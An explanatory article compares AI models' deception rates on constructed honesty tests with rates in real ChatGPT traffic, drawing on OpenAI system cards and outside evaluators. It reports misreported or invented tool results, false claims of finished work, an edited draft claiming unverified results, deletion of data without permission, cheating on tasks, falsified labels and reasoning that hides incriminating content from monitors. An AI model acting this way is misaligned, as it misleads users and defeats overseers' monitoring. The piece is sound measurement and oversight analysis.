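# Why AI models' deception rates differ between honesty tests and real conversations

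## What the two kinds of deception rate are

A deception rate is the share of an AI model's replies that mislead the user about what the model did or how it reached its answer. Companies that build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT publish two kinds of deception rate when they release a new model. They measure one by writing prompts that tempt the model to mislead and counting how often it does, and the other by counting misleading replies in a sample of conversations with real users. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model.

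OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. When OpenAI asked o3 questions about images but left the images out, 87% of its replies were deceptive. That is about eighteen times the rate in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where about 4.8% were deceptive. Both figures appear in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 to report its safety tests. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), published the same day, includes the same two results, with the test figure at 86.7%.

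### Deception and factual error

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, which is a separate question from whether the reply is true. The company kept that definition four months later in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. Applying the definition means comparing the reply with the log of what the model did, such as which tools it ran, and with the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its reply, which developers usually hide from the user.

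Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened, and the model answers 1932 when the right year is 1934. If the chain of thought shows the model recalling 1932 and moving on, the answer is a factual error but not deception, because it matches the model's reasoning. If the model instead writes in its chain of thought that it doesn't know the year but 1932 sounds plausible, the same answer is deceptive because it presents a guess as a fact. A true answer can also be deceptive. If the model tried a web search, received an error message, and then wrote that its search results gave 1934, the date would be right but the model would have misrepresented where it came from.

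The definition does not require an intent to mislead, and OpenAI attributes part of the behavior to training. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high scores make similar attempts more likely. If the grader cannot tell a bluff from a solution, it rewards both. A model can therefore learn to sound certain, or to report work as finished, while its reasoning shows doubt. OpenAI had seen o3 claim actions it had not taken and describe prior experiences it could not have had.

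OpenAI measures factual error separately, with a grading model that looks up a reply's claims on the web. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, 22.0% of o3's replies to prompts representative of real use contained at least one major false claim. That is more than four times its deception rate on representative conversations, which was 4.8%. The chart also gives a figure of 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, the model that replaced o3, but this is the share of its replies with a major factual error. Its deception rate on representative conversations was 2.1%.

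### From a tempting prompt to a test rate

An honesty test set is a collection of prompts or tasks in which misleading the user is easier than being honest. For the 87% figure, OpenAI took CharXiv, a public set of questions about charts, and deleted every chart. A model might be asked which of two curves peaks first without being shown the curves. The honest reply is to point out that the image is missing, and any confident answer falsely implies that the model saw it. OpenAI builds other tests the same way, by removing something the task needs, such as a working search tool.

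This construction makes the test different from ordinary use. A model can typically answer a user's question both honestly and helpfully, but in the test, being honest always requires admitting failure.

Once researchers have the prompts, they run the model on each one and save the replies. The settings they use may differ from those in the product. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, without the standing instructions that its products, including ChatGPT, use to discourage deception, because it wanted to measure the model's baseline behavior (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

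Then a grader, typically another language model, labels each reply. The criterion can be as simple as whether the model attempted an answer at all, which is what OpenAI measured in the missing-image test for GPT-5.2. The test rate is the share of replies labeled deceptive.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks in its Astra tests because they were likely to draw out dishonesty, and it does not expect the resulting rates to match the rate in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains a similar warning about a set of tests for disallowed content, which OpenAI assembled from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Even prompts from real users can give an unrepresentative rate if testers pick them for being difficult.

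Researchers build test sets because some situations are rare in real conversations. If users forget to attach an image once in 10,000 messages, a random sample of 200,000 messages contains about twenty such cases, too few to measure the deception rate precisely. A test set can include a thousand such cases.

### From real conversations to a production rate

Developers call the conversations that users have with a released model "production traffic". A production rate is the share of replies in a sample of that traffic that a classifier labels deceptive.

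OpenAI gave few details about the sample behind o3's 4.8%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later paper by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure much more fully for the GPT-5 series. They worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Williams and colleagues gave every eligible user message the same chance of being sampled. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It omits temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and everyone who uses the models through the programming interface or the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, it also omits conversations with file attachments. They describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

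Software then removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information. The remaining text went to a monitor, a second model that reads a conversation, often together with the chain of thought, and labels the reply. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking for this, with separate instructions for each type of misbehavior. These types included misstated or invented tool results, claims to be working in the background when no work was going on, and statements that the model presented as true after indicating in its chain of thought that they were not. Each monitor labeled only the last reply in the conversation. For GPT-5.4, the monitors flagged about 207 of every 100,000 replies for misstated or invented tool results.

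Without the chain of thought, a monitor that sees only the sentence about the bridge and 1932 can't distinguish a guess from a memory. OpenAI noted in 2025 that models without readable reasoning may also deceive users and are much harder to study. This problem has since become more pressing, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A low production rate for such a model could mean that it behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less.

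"Production" also covers somewhat different kinds of data. The 1.6% rate for GPT-5.2 came from A/B tests before release, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares it with the old one. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model write a new final reply, and labeled the results. This method, called deployment simulation, forecasts a production rate before the model has any public users. All these procedures are designed to reproduce the usual mix of requests, unlike test sets, which are deliberately unrepresentative.

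Monitors make mistakes, and three terms describe how many. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are deceptive. Recall is the share of deceptive replies that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags. Take 1,000 replies of which 50 are deceptive, and a monitor that flags 60, of which 40 are correct. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. It has wrongly flagged 20 of the 950 honest replies, a false-positive rate of 2.1%. The published production rate in this example would be 6%, since 60 replies in 1,000 carry a flag, while the true rate is 5%. (For the monitor behind o3's 4.8%, OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.)

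### A conditional chance and an overall frequency

Even if all the monitor's labels were correct, the two rates would still estimate different quantities.

A test rate estimates a conditional chance: given a situation of a certain type, how likely is the model to deceive? For o3 the situation is a question about an image that is not there. A production rate estimates an overall frequency: across everything that users happened to ask, how often did the model deceive? The frequency is an average of the conditional chances, with each situation weighted by how often it comes up:

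overall rate = sum, over all situations, of (share of traffic in that situation × chance of deception in that situation)

Both of o3's deception rates, 87% on missing-image questions and 4.8% across real traffic, can be right if such questions are rare in that traffic. Suppose 1% of requests are impossible in the way the missing-image questions are and carry an 87% chance of deception, while the other 99% carry a 4% chance. The overall rate is then 0.87 + 3.96 percentage points, or about 4.8%. These shares are made up. Nobody has measured the real ones for o3, and many other combinations would give the same total. But if o3 deceives in 87% of missing-image cases wherever they occur, and the monitor catches all of those deceptions, such cases can make up at most about 5.5% of the traffic, because a larger share would by itself push the total above 4.8%.

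A deception rate measured in a test is specific to that test, and fairly small changes to the test can change the rate. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, ran GPT-5 through an evaluation called Log Falsification with two wordings of the model's goal. The deception rate was 3.4% when the goal was stated mildly and 21% when it was stated strongly, along the lines of telling the model that nothing else matters. Any figure for GPT-5's deception rate under testing therefore needs to specify the test.

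Production rates also depend on what users ask for. In the example above, raising the share of impossible requests from 1% to 5% increases the overall rate from 4.8% to about 8.2%, even though the model is the same. Something like this may happen in practice. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than between models. They caution that OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests are only part of the possible explanation.

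Sampling real traffic has its own weakness, because it misses behavior that hardly ever happens. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, OpenAI puts the lowest rate its method can measure at about one case in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still uses targeted tests for anything rarer, which is one reason system cards continue to report both kinds of rate.

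The most favorable explanation for the gap between o3's two deception rates is that o3 bluffs when a task is impossible, but users seldom give it impossible tasks. The same gap could also arise if the test grader counted replies that the production monitor would not have flagged, if the monitor missed much of the deception in real conversations, or if o3 behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each would change what someone should expect from o3 in use.

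## Setting the published figures side by side

OpenAI has published deception rates in tests and an overall rate in production for four models. Its August 2025 system card covers o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and its December 2025 card covers GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both cards report results from the same three kinds of impossible task: a question about a missing chart, a web search that always fails, and a coding job that cannot succeed.

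### How the tests work

The missing-image test uses CharXiv questions with their charts deleted. In August OpenAI gave one rate per model, but in December it split the results by how strictly the prompt controlled the answer's format. A strict prompt might include the instruction "Only output an integer", which forces the model to either break the format to say the chart is missing or invent a number. A lenient prompt leaves room for a sentence of explanation.

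In the browsing test, OpenAI poses questions that require a web search and makes every call to the browsing tool return an error. An honest reply reports the failure and could add what the model remembers, labeled as memory. The grader has more evidence here than in the missing-image test, because the log contains error messages that contradict any claim of a successful search.

The coding test is longer. The model works as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps before it writes a final report to the user. The task is impossible to complete, and OpenAI's examples of the reasons are a missing network connection, missing hardware, and a job too large for the model to finish. For instance, a model might be asked to measure how much faster a program runs on a graphics card when the machine doesn't have one. It can write plausible code, but any speedup it reports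 is made up. In some of the December tasks, the request doesn't match the codebase.

OpenAI's December card also includes a set of challenging prompts modeled on ChatGPT traffic in which earlier models had been deceptive. OpenAI calls this set "adversarial", and the deception rate measured on it is a test rate, even though the prompts resemble real ones.

The August card also reports results on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. The score is the share of these questions that the model correctly declines to answer. GPT-5 Thinking scored 53% and o3 scored 44%. Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a deception rate, because a model that answers one of these questions may simply have failed to detect the flaw in it.

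### The rates for four models

The figure in brackets is the test rate divided by the same model's production rate.

| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% (9.8) | 17% (8.1) | 17.6% (2.3) | 25.6% (16.0) |
| Browsing with a broken tool | 61% (12.7) | 11% (5.2) | 9.4% (1.2) | 9.1% (5.7) |
| Missing image, single version | 87% (18.1) | 9% (4.3) | – | – |
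| Missing image, strict output | – | – | 34.3% (4.5) | 88.8% (55.5) |
| Missing image, lenient output | – | – | 34.1% (4.4) | 54% (33.8) |
| Challenging prompts | – | – | 11.8% (1.5) | 5.4% (3.4) |
| **Production traffic** | **4.8%** | **2.1%** | **7.7%** | **1.6%** |

OpenAI's tables give no margins of error, so a difference as small as 9.4% versus 9.1% on browsing can't be taken as a real change. Comparisons within one card are also more reliable than those between the two cards, because OpenAI changed the missing-image test and drew its production samples differently.

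Every test rate in the table is higher than the production rate for the same model. The test rate is about 1.2 times the production rate for GPT-5.1 on browsing, but about 55 times for GPT-5.2 on missing images with strict output. For GPT-5.2 alone, the ratio ranges from 3.4 to 55, depending on the test.

In these figures, the ratio of a model's deception rate on a test to its rate in production doesn't reliably predict the next model's production rate. For coding, dividing GPT-5's 17% by o3's ratio of 9.8 predicts a production rate of 1.7%, close to the 2.1% that OpenAI measured. But dividing GPT-5.1's 17.6% by GPT-5's ratio of 8.1 predicts 2.2%, and the measured rate was 7.7%. The prediction is further off for the missing-image test, where dividing GPT-5.2's 88.8% by GPT-5.1's ratio under strict output predicts that about 20% of GPT-5.2's replies in production would be deceptive. OpenAI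 measured 1.6%.

A ratio can also change a lot when the test result barely changes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well on the browsing test, but the ratio rose from 1.2 to 5.7 because the production rate fell. A large ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that a model did badly on the test. GPT-5.1's ratio was close to 1 because its production rate was unusually high, so the ratio doesn't show that the browsing test resembles ordinary use.

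### How the rates changed from model to model

If the two kinds of rate rise and fall together, someone choosing between an old model and a new one may not need a conversion factor.

Deception rates fell from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking both in the tests and in real conversations. They fell by a factor of 2.8 on coding, 5.5 on browsing and 9.7 on missing images, but by only 2.3 in real conversations, so the tests made the improvement look larger than it was in actual use. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks much like those in the tests.

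OpenAI sorted the flagged replies from production by type of deception and found that GPT-5 did better than o3 on every type except leaving out citations that the model's standing instructions required. In many of those cases, there was nothing relevant to cite.

The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 looks different, though measuring it requires comparing figures across the two cards. Coding deception barely moved, from 17% to 17.6%, and browsing deception fell slightly, from 11% to 9.4%. The production rate more than tripled, from 2.1% to 7.7%. Among the tests, only the missing-image test also showed a sharp rise, from 9% to about 34%, and OpenAI had changed that test in between. Some of the increase in production could reflect a change in the monitor, for which the December card gives no precision or recall. OpenAI evidently considers the two cards comparable enough for some purposes, since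 it describes GPT-5.2's 1.6% as slightly lower than GPT-5's rate.

A new behavior may also have contributed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, which OpenAI counts as deceptive. Tests that delete charts or break the search tool would not reveal this behavior, because it does not depend on the task being impossible.

The production and test figures disagree most clearly in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, where both sets come from the same card. The deception rate in production fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while coding deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6% and missing-image deception under strict output rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. Browsing deception stayed about the same.

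OpenAI attributes part of the increase in the missing-image rate to the strict format instructions. In the table, those instructions raised GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points but made no difference to GPT-5.1's, which was about 34% either way. GPT-5.2's rate was still 54% under lenient output, so the format can't account for the whole increase.

The challenging prompts were the only test on which deception rates clearly changed in the same direction as in production. Deception on them fell from 11.8% to 5.4%, a factor of 2.2, which is less than half the improvement in production. It makes sense that prompts modeled on real use would track real use better than questions about deleted charts, but the evidence here is one comparison between two models.

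Across all four models, production rates are only loosely connected to test results. GPT-5.1 had the highest production rate but did not come last on any of the three impossible-task tests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest production rate but the highest missing-image rate.

### What OpenAI's later cards include

These four models remain the best evidence for comparing the two kinds of rate, because OpenAI soon changed what it published. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026 omitted the impossible-task deception rates. It charted how often GPT-5.4's replies in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations showed each type of deception, but gave no overall rate.

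The missing total is hard to reconstruct because the research behind this method used a separate monitor for each category, so one reply could receive several flags. If a model invents a search result and then overstates its confidence in it, adding up the categories counts that reply twice. OpenAI meant the chart only to reveal any large deterioration before release, and it concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause a very significant increase in misaligned behavior.

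OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) takes the same approach. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories and worse in others. It appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects this is partly because its privacy software removes identifying details from conversations, which can make a correct statement look invented. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 and got different rates from those in the original conversations. Since the model was the same, the difference points to bias in the method.

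OpenAI reports that in simulated ChatGPT use, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often. Both changes passed a statistical test with a threshold of 0.1, which up to one comparison in ten would pass by chance if the models behaved identically. OpenAI made several comparisons without correcting for their number. If there were ten categories and no real differences, one might well pass by chance. The 10% reduction is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

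Two figures based on real use can also disagree, as Sol's do. Besides the ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff, in which Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Some of these actions, such as deleting data without permission, are not necessarily deceptive. But OpenAI's examples include a plainly deceptive one, in which Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, knowing that it had not. A user who relies on Sol for long coding jobs would learn little about that risk from its ChatGPT figures.

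The alignment section of the Sol card has no constructed test that yields a deception rate. It includes tasks that check for false promises of background work, but OpenAI uses them to measure how well a monitor can detect the behavior from the model's reasoning, not how often the model does it.

OpenAI resumed reporting constructed honesty tests with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reports two, Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool, and did not bring back the missing-image test. Coding Deception counts misleading statements in the final report on a coding task, such as claims to have run checks that the model never ran. In Broken Search Tool, the model gets a question that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts replies that fail to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's rate was four times Astra's on Coding Deception and ten times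 Astra's on Broken Search Tool.

For real use, the alignment section of the Astra card covers only OpenAI's internal coding work. The company took 54,218 past tasks, had both Sol and Astra redo the final turn of each, and used another model to simulate the responses of any tools they called. A monitor then graded the results for misaligned behavior on a severity scale from 0 to 4:

- At severity 3 or above, it flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).
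- At severity 1 or 2, it flagged 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's.

Most misaligned behavior in this traffic is minor, such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the model achieved. The 13.62% is not comparable to GPT-5.2's 1.6% because it covers many kinds of misbehavior besides deception and comes from long coding tasks done by OpenAI employees.

The comparison between Sol and Astra resembles the earlier one between o3 and GPT-5. Astra did better on both kinds of measure, and the improvement was again larger on the tests (factors of four and ten) than in the flags (1.4 for minor flags and 2.1 for serious ones). The two sets of factors are only roughly comparable, because the flags also cover behavior that the honesty tests do not.

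Both kinds of figure are now available for Sol, but in different cards. Sol's own card gives its rates by category on ChatGPT conversations, and Astra's card gives Sol's results on the two honesty tests, where Sol is the baseline. There is no overall production rate for Sol, so a ratio comparable to those in the table still can't be calculated.

OpenAI has kept revising the tests since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists Blocker Deception where the Astra card had Coding Deception, followed by Broken Search Tool. Later that month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, kept the section on deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI did not publicly release GPT-6.1 Astra. It scrapped the model for not meeting safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels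 GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

Blocker Deception appears again in OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline doesn't identify the comparison model. It is also hard to infer much about everyday use from a doubling without a starting rate, and the earlier models give no reason to expect the production rate to double too.

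### Other developers and outside testers

The table includes only OpenAI models. No model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to have both a deception rate from constructed honesty tests and an overall deception rate from conversations with users.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organizations in April 2026, reports that earlier versions of the model hid what they had done in under 0.001% of interactions. That is less than one in 100,000, close to the rarest behavior that OpenAI's replay method can measure. The figure covers one narrow kind of concealment, so it can't be compared with a figure like 1.6%, which includes everything from invented citations to overconfidence. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found activity associated with concealment, even where the model's written reasoning was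 ambiguous. A monitor that only reads text could miss such cases.

Organizations outside the AI companies can prompt a model, but they don't have the developer's records of its conversations with users. The public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 therefore reports results from scenarios that Gray Swan built, and it can't measure how often models deceive users in real conversations.

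Outside tests can still reveal large differences between models. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. According to results OpenAI published, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was about 200 times Astra's, a far larger gap than on OpenAI's own honesty tests. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo does not regard these low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognized that it was being tested.

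Testers sometimes find dishonest behavior while measuring something else. METR (2026), which estimates how long a task an AI model can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. After METR threw out those attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It estimated 71 hours for Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

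## Checking whether both figures count the same thing

Dividing a test rate by a production rate assumes that both count the same kind of reply. This is only partly true of OpenAI's figures, because the missing-image grader and the production monitor follow different labeling rules. The list of behaviors that count as deceptive in production has also changed between publications.

### Two labeling rules

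OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 on the missing-image test by whether it attempted an answer, which a grader can tell from the reply alone. The production monitor also has to compare the reply with the model's reasoning and actions.

The two rules often agree. A model that knows it has no chart and gives a number anyway has both attempted an answer and misled the user. But suppose someone asks how many bars in a chart rise above 50 and forgets to attach the chart. Here are four invented outcomes, and the rules disagree on three of them:

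| Chain of thought | Reply | Attempts an answer? | Misrepresents reasoning or actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the chart is missing and guesses | "4" | Yes | Yes |
| Describes a chart that isn't there and counts its bars | "4" | Yes | Probably not |
| Notes that the chart is missing and guesses | "I don't see a chart. My guess without it would be 4." | Yes | No |
| Notes that the chart is missing and does nothing further | "I tried to open the chart twice, but it wouldn't load." | No | Yes |

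A model that imagines a chart and reports what it imagined is hard to classify as honest or deceptive. One could argue that the reply misrepresents what the model did, since it never saw a chart. But the reply matches the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's production category for fabricated facts covers only claims that the chain of thought indicates are untrue. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to "hallucinate" answers about missing images, and that word fits imagined charts at least as well as it fits answers the model knew were made up. OpenAI did not report how many answers were of each kind.

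The browsing test may have the same problem. OpenAI says it took a similar approach there. If that includes the scoring, a model that reported the search errors and then offered a date from memory would fail the test despite being honest.

OpenAI words the rule differently in the August card, where it reports the share of replies "classified as deceptive" on the missing-image test, as it does for the coding and browsing tests. Both descriptions may refer to the same grader. If they don't, some of the increase from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% came from a broader rule rather than the model.

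In other tests, OpenAI has found that labels based on reasoning can differ from labels based on answers for the same replies. These tests, which OpenAI added to several cards in April 2026, check how well a monitor can infer a model's behavior from its chain of thought. In one, the model receives a hint through its memory, and a grader judges whether the hint biased the final answer. OpenAI found many cases in which GPT-5.2 openly used the hint in its chain of thought, so the monitor flagged it, but the grader found no bias in the answer.

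Another of these tests measures scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's or user's wishes. The monitor often flagged GPT-5.4 for behavior that looked broadly suspicious but wasn't the failure the answer grader counted. It also missed some behavior that the answer grader counted, such as attempting misconduct and then admitting it. OpenAI concluded that much of GPT-5.4's apparent decline on this test may come from the mismatch between the two labels, and it dropped both tests until it could repair them. Neither test involves missing images, so they can't show how often the labels would differ there.

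Labels for some types of deception depend more on the chain of thought than labels for others. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, estimated production rates by having OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public chatbot conversations. When they repeated the labeling with the chain of thought hidden from the grader, the average error of the estimates across types of misbehavior grew slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, the type in the earlier bridge example.

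### OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2's higher test rates

OpenAI gave a reason for each of the two test rates that rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. For the missing-images test, it said that some prompts required a strict format, such as a bare integer, and GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. That explains only part of the rise, since the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the output requirements were lenient.

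The format rule also left the model a choice. GPT-5.1 faced strict prompts too, and it did not attempt an answer about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 differs in how it trades off following a format instruction against saying that it can't answer, so this is a change in the model's behavior and not just a quirk of the test. The change matters in practice because someone who runs thousands of charts through a program and collects one integer for each couldn't tell which integers were guesses.

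For the coding test, OpenAI's reason concerns tasks in which the request doesn't match the codebase, such as fixing a payment module in a project that has none. GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI did not intend this but calls it arguably benign, since the model was attempting the task in good faith, not claiming success without trying.

Whether such a reply is deceptive depends on the final report. "There was no payment module, so I wrote one" is honest, while "I fixed the bug in your payment module" is not. If the grader counted both as deceptive, the coding rate of 25.6% overstates deception as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were mismatched in this way or the model's deception rate on them. The overall rate rose by 8 points, so if mismatched tasks made up 10% of the test, the rate on them would have had to rise by 80 points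 to explain the whole increase. If they made up a quarter, 32 points would be enough.

A breakdown by type of obstacle would settle the question. OpenAI published one for the August coding test, where GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of 11 types, but the December card gives only the total. For now, the explanation for coding is plausible but has much less evidence than the one for missing images.

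In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts the defense that a model asked for only an integer should give one, and that it has no good way to decline unless it and the user have agreed on a signal such as −1 for "no answer". He still reads the results as a sign that OpenAI concentrated its training on common tasks while the underlying tendency to deceive got "modestly worse".

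The rise under lenient prompts somewhat supports this reading. But the browsing rate barely moved and the rate on challenging prompts fell by half, so the case for a worse underlying tendency depends on the missing-image and coding tests. On those tests, the model may have been guessing or trying too hard without misrepresenting its reasoning.

A benchmark result in the same review is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 guesses more often than GPT-5.1. On an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong guesses equally, GPT-5.2 scored −4% and GPT-5.1 scored +2%. The lower score could also mean that GPT-5.2 knows less. But if GPT-5.2 is less willing to leave a question unanswered, an attempt-based test would pick that up.

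The labeling rule might also help explain why the deception rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction as the rate in production. Those prompts resemble real requests, but OpenAI may also have labeled the replies with something closer to its production monitor. The card doesn't describe the grader for that row.

### What counts as deception in production

Williams and colleagues tracked eight kinds of behavior that OpenAI has treated as deceptive. The table shows how often their monitors flagged each kind in GPT-5.2's production traffic. The last column lists the impossible-task tests that could trigger each kind, judging by OpenAI's descriptions.

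| Category | What the monitor looks for | Flags per 100,000 replies | Tests that probe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Stating something as true when the chain of thought indicates it isn't | 267.7 | Missing image, browsing |
| Misrepresented work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so | 256.0 | Coding |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or partial information as certain or complete | 244.0 | Missing image, browsing |
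| Lying about tools | Misreporting a tool's output or inventing a result | 65.0 | Browsing, coding |
| Claimed real-world experience | Claiming to have personally done, owned or known something in the physical world | 49.0 | None |
| Needless confirmation | Asking for confirmation or clarification it doesn't need instead of doing the task | 45.0 | None |
| Claimed background work | Telling the user that work is under way when it isn't | 16.0 | None |
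| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search | 11.0 | None |

The four categories of deception that the tests probe account for about 87% of the flags, but the tests elicit each type in only one or two situations. The missing-image test elicits fabrication by removing a chart, whereas a model could also fabricate a fact when a user asks an ordinary history question. A developer could train a model to stop fabricating answers about missing charts without changing how it answers the history question.

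The tests don't cover the other four categories. A model has no reason to respond to a deleted chart by recommending a restaurant where it claims to have eaten, or by promising a finished report within the hour.

Asking for needless confirmation can lower a model's deception rate on the test while raising it in production. When an image is missing, the right reply is to ask the user for it. A model that asked for clarification on every request would therefore do perfectly on the missing-image test, but in production it would be flagged for every unnecessary question.

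Needless requests for confirmation also might not fit OpenAI's definition of deception. A model that asks "Shall I go ahead?" makes no false claim about its reasoning or actions, although the question could mislead if the chain of thought shows the model stalling. This category makes up less than 5% of GPT-5.2's flags, so removing it would change the total only slightly.

The list has changed. In August 2025 it included failing to cite sources when the standing instructions required it. In December OpenAI named fabricated citations and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get credit for it), and indicated that there were other categories. The GPT-5.4 card added needless confirmation and calculator use to the behaviors from the GPT-5 card. Totals from different dates can therefore cover different behaviors.

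### Two production rates for GPT-5.2

These differences affect even two production figures for the same model. OpenAI put GPT-5.2's production rate at 1.6%. The eight category rates in the table add up to 953.7 flags per 100,000 replies, or 0.95%. Williams and colleagues report the categories separately and did not publish this total.

It is also an upper limit, because one reply can fall into several categories. The lower limit is 0.27%, which would be the share of deceptive replies if every flagged reply were among those flagged for fabricated facts. The real figure under this procedure lies between the two, and OpenAI's 1.6% is at least 1.7 times that figure.

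Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and labeled one reply in each, which gives about 1,900 flags. Random variation would normally change a count of that size by only a few percent. But the two measurements differed in several other ways:

- OpenAI took the 1.6% from A/B tests before GPT-5.2's release. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from December 11, 2025, the day OpenAI published the card, to January 31, 2026.
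- The December figure covered an open-ended list of behaviors that included reward hacking in general. The later study used a fixed list of slightly refined categories, in which calculator hacking is the only behavior with "hacking" in its usual sense.
- For the December figure, OpenAI says only that it used monitors that reason about the chain of thought. The later study ran GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting, with separate instructions for each category.
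- The later study left out conversations with file attachments, among other traffic. Missing or unreadable files could give a model a reason to bluff, so this might have lowered the rate.

The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each difference contributed. Small clerical errors can matter too. When Williams and colleagues registered their analysis plan, they recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and they corrected it after seeing the results. With the wrong number, the eight categories would have added up to 0.76%.

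Any comparison with production depends on which production figure is used. GPT-5.2's missing-image rate under strict output was about 55 times its production rate of 1.6%, but at least 93 times the rate implied by the later study. With the later study's figure, the improvement over GPT-5.1 in production would also look larger, a factor of 8 instead of the 4.8 in OpenAI's December card.

### What to check before comparing two rates

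- Labeling rule: does a flag mean that the model attempted an answer, or that its reply misrepresented its reasoning or actions? It also helps to know whether the grader could read the chain of thought.
- Unit: is the rate per reply or per conversation? A "turn" in OpenAI's research is one reply from the model, though in agentic work that reply can follow hundreds of tool calls. If 1.6% of replies are deceptive and each reply is independent of the others, a conversation with ten replies has about a 15% chance of containing at least one deceptive reply.
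- Model version: did users get the version that the developer measured? GPT-5's production rate of 2.1% came from a near-final version. When OpenAI lists an older model for comparison, it uses the latest version of that model, which can score differently from the one it launched.
- Date: do both figures come from the same publication? In the safety tests of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and datasets.
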